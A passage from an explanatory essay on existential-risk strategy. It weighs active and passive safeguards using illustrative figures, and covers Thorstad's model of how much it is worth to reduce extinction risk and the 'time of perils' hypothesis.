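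The condition becomes harder to meet as the world gets safer, because each halving of the risk removes less than the one before. If the chance of extinction starts at 1 in 1,000, the first halving removes 1 in 2,000, the second 1 in 4,000 and the third 1 in 8,000. If each halving came from a measure with a 1 in 5,000 risk of backfiring, only the first two would be worth having.

False alarms can make a safeguard do more harm than good, even if it works well in a real emergency. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose there is a 1 per cent chance per century that a runaway AI would cause an existential catastrophe. An automatic system that shut down the world's power and communications would stop it 80 per cent of the time, but each shutdown would have a 1 in 500 chance of causing a permanent collapse.

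| Design | False alarms per century | Risk removed | Risk added | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect detection of false alarms | 0 | 0.8% | Almost none | Worth having |
| Occasional errors | 4 | 0.8% | 0.8% | No net benefit |
| Frequent errors | 10 | 0.8% | 2% | Harmful |
| With a slower second check | 1 | 0.6% | 0.2% | Worth having |

The last design stops fewer real emergencies because the second check takes time, but it is much safer than the version with frequent errors. Someone who tested the system only in simulated emergencies would probably choose the less safe design.

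False alarms affect passive measures too. People who shelter for nothing lose a night's sleep, and after several such nights they may ignore the siren. An unnecessary evacuation can kill people. But these errors are very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe, which is an advantage of passive measures. Moral hazard, if it exists, would add some risk to them.

Safeguards can also affect each other. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that travel restrictions during a pandemic might delay research on a treatment, but might also incidentally hinder a terrorist group. Their formula omits these interactions, so planners would have to add them separately.

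### Ending the danger or getting through it

The layers describe the risk over a single period, such as a century. Supporters of active measures may object that this leaves out the main advantage of such measures, which is that a successful one might end a danger for good. A refuge leaves the danger in place and has to work every time disaster strikes. If humanity has a long future, a permanent solution could be worth far more than a temporary one.

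The philosopher David Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, uses a simple model that helps to test this claim. He takes it from Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Every century that humanity survives has the same value, v, and every century has the same risk of extinction, r. Nothing after an extinction has any value. The expected value of the future is therefore:

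v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)<sup>2</sup> + v(1 − r)<sup>3</sup> + … = v(1 − r) ÷ r

At a risk of 20 per cent per century, the future is worth 4v, the same as four centuries. The table shows what happens if people reduce the risk.

| Risk this century | Risk in every later century | Value of the future |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 4v |
| 10% | 20% | 4.5v |
| 0% | 20% | 5v |
| 10% | 10% | 9v |

Halving the risk for one century adds only 0.5v, while halving it permanently adds 5v. In general, removing a fraction f of this century's risk adds fv, whatever the level of risk. A higher risk leaves more danger to remove, but it also shortens the future that the people saved can expect, and these two effects cancel out. Even removing all risk for ten centuries would add only 10v, because the danger would return afterwards.

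The model strongly supports permanent measures, but this is not the same as supporting active ones, many of which are temporary. An arrest stops one terrorist, and a strike on a laboratory may delay a weapon by a few years. Muñoz Morán calls the length of a measure's effect its *persistence*. He contrasts a law limiting the computing power used for AI, which a new government might repeal after five years, with a shield in space that might protect the Earth from asteroids for thousands of years.

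An active measure reduces risk permanently only if people can't rebuild what it destroyed, or if some institution keeps stopping them. The first condition is hard to meet when the danger comes from knowledge that many people have. The second requires an institution that lasts as long as the danger does, and Thorstad doubts that anything founded today will still be reducing risk millions of years from now.

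Other dangers also limit the benefit. If engineered viruses accounted for 5 of the 20 percentage points of risk per century (an invented share), ending that danger forever would leave a risk of 15 per cent, and the future would be worth about 5.7v instead of 4v. Much of that gain would disappear if new technologies brought the risk back up to 20 per cent, as they might.

Passive measures can be permanent as well. Permanently halving the chance that a global catastrophe kills everyone would reduce r just as much as permanently halving the chance that the catastrophe starts. Building codes could require clean air as routinely as they require fire safety, and people could use methods of growing food without sunlight for as long as they remembered them. Like treaties, though, these measures need upkeep. Grain reserves, for example, have to be restocked.

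Self-sufficient settlements beyond the Earth are the most ambitious passive measure. The astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that humanity can't survive in the long term without them. Thorstad agrees that they would greatly reduce natural risks such as asteroids, but Ord estimates the chance of a natural existential catastrophe over the next century at only 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 6 for all existential risks combined. A superintelligent AI or a determined group with a pathogen could probably reach Mars. Settlements light years apart would have more warning, but it will probably be millennia before we can build them.

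### If the dangerous period is short

A temporary measure can still be extremely valuable if the danger will soon fall for other reasons. The idea that it will is called the *time of perils* hypothesis, which Thorstad takes from the astronomer Carl Sagan. Technology has given humanity the power to destroy itself, but if humanity survives the next few centuries, it may learn to manage that power and become much safer.

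Thorstad's later version of the paper, *High risk, low reward*, compares two people who each have a 20 per cent chance of dying every day. It makes sense for the one who faces this danger only for a weekend to try very hard to survive. Almost nothing will save the one who faces it for a year, so they might as well enjoy the time they have.

He calculates the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk, assuming the risk is 20 per cent per century during the dangerous period and much lower afterwards.

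| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk of 1% per century | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6v | 16v | 160v |
| 10 centuries | 0.4v | 2.8v | 26.9v |
| 50 centuries | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |

In the simple model, the same measure would be worth only 0.1v. It would be worth far more in a time of perils, provided the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. But the calculation doesn't depend on whether the measure is active or passive. A refuge that removed a tenth of this century's risk would be worth as much as an asteroid interceptor that did the same, because both would help humanity reach the safe period.

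Thorstad doubts that a safe period is coming. Ord hopes that humanity will become wiser, more patient and more united, but Thorstad finds little explanation of how this would reduce risk so dramatically. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner offers a more precise argument. In his model, people value extra consumption less as they become richer and have more to lose, so they move workers and research into safety:

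Risk = constant × consumption<sup>ε</sup> ÷ safety output<sup>β</sup>

The exponents ε and β measure how strongly consumption and safety work affect risk. If consumption doesn't raise risk much faster than safety work reduces it, the best policy can eventually drive risk towards zero. Thorstad objects that the worst dangers come from new technology more than from consumption, and that safety technology can itself be dangerous. Countries may also spend too little on safety because others share the benefit.

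These are good reasons not to assume a time of perils, but even a modest chance of one changes the result. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the dangerous period lasts two centuries and the risk then falls to 0.1 per cent per century, and a 90 per cent chance that the risk never falls. Removing a tenth of this century's risk would then be worth about 1.7v on average, 17 times its value in the simple model. Thorstad also leaves open whether AI could end the dangerous period, the possibility supporters of pivotal acts care about most.

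The reply *Extinction risk and longtermism* argues that even a constant risk might be far below 0.1 per cent a year. Removing a fixed amount of risk is worth more when less risk remains, so a world with few other dangers gains more from dealing with any one danger. Removing one percentage point of this century's risk is worth 0.05v if the risk is 20 per cent per century, but 0.5v if it is 2 per cent.

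The prospect of ending the danger can also make reckless action look reasonable. Suppose an active measure, if it worked, would immediately and permanently cut the risk from 20 per cent to 0.1 per cent per century, making the future worth 999v instead of 4v. On these figures, using it would be better than doing nothing even if it had a 99 per cent chance of causing immediate extinction.

The comparison would change if people could make the measure safe by waiting a century. They would have an 80 per cent chance of surviving the wait, so waiting would be worth about 800v, and acting now would be better only if the backfire risk was below about 20 per cent. If refuges and other passive measures halved the danger during the wait, waiting would be worth about 900v, and the highest acceptable backfire risk would fall to about 10 per cent.
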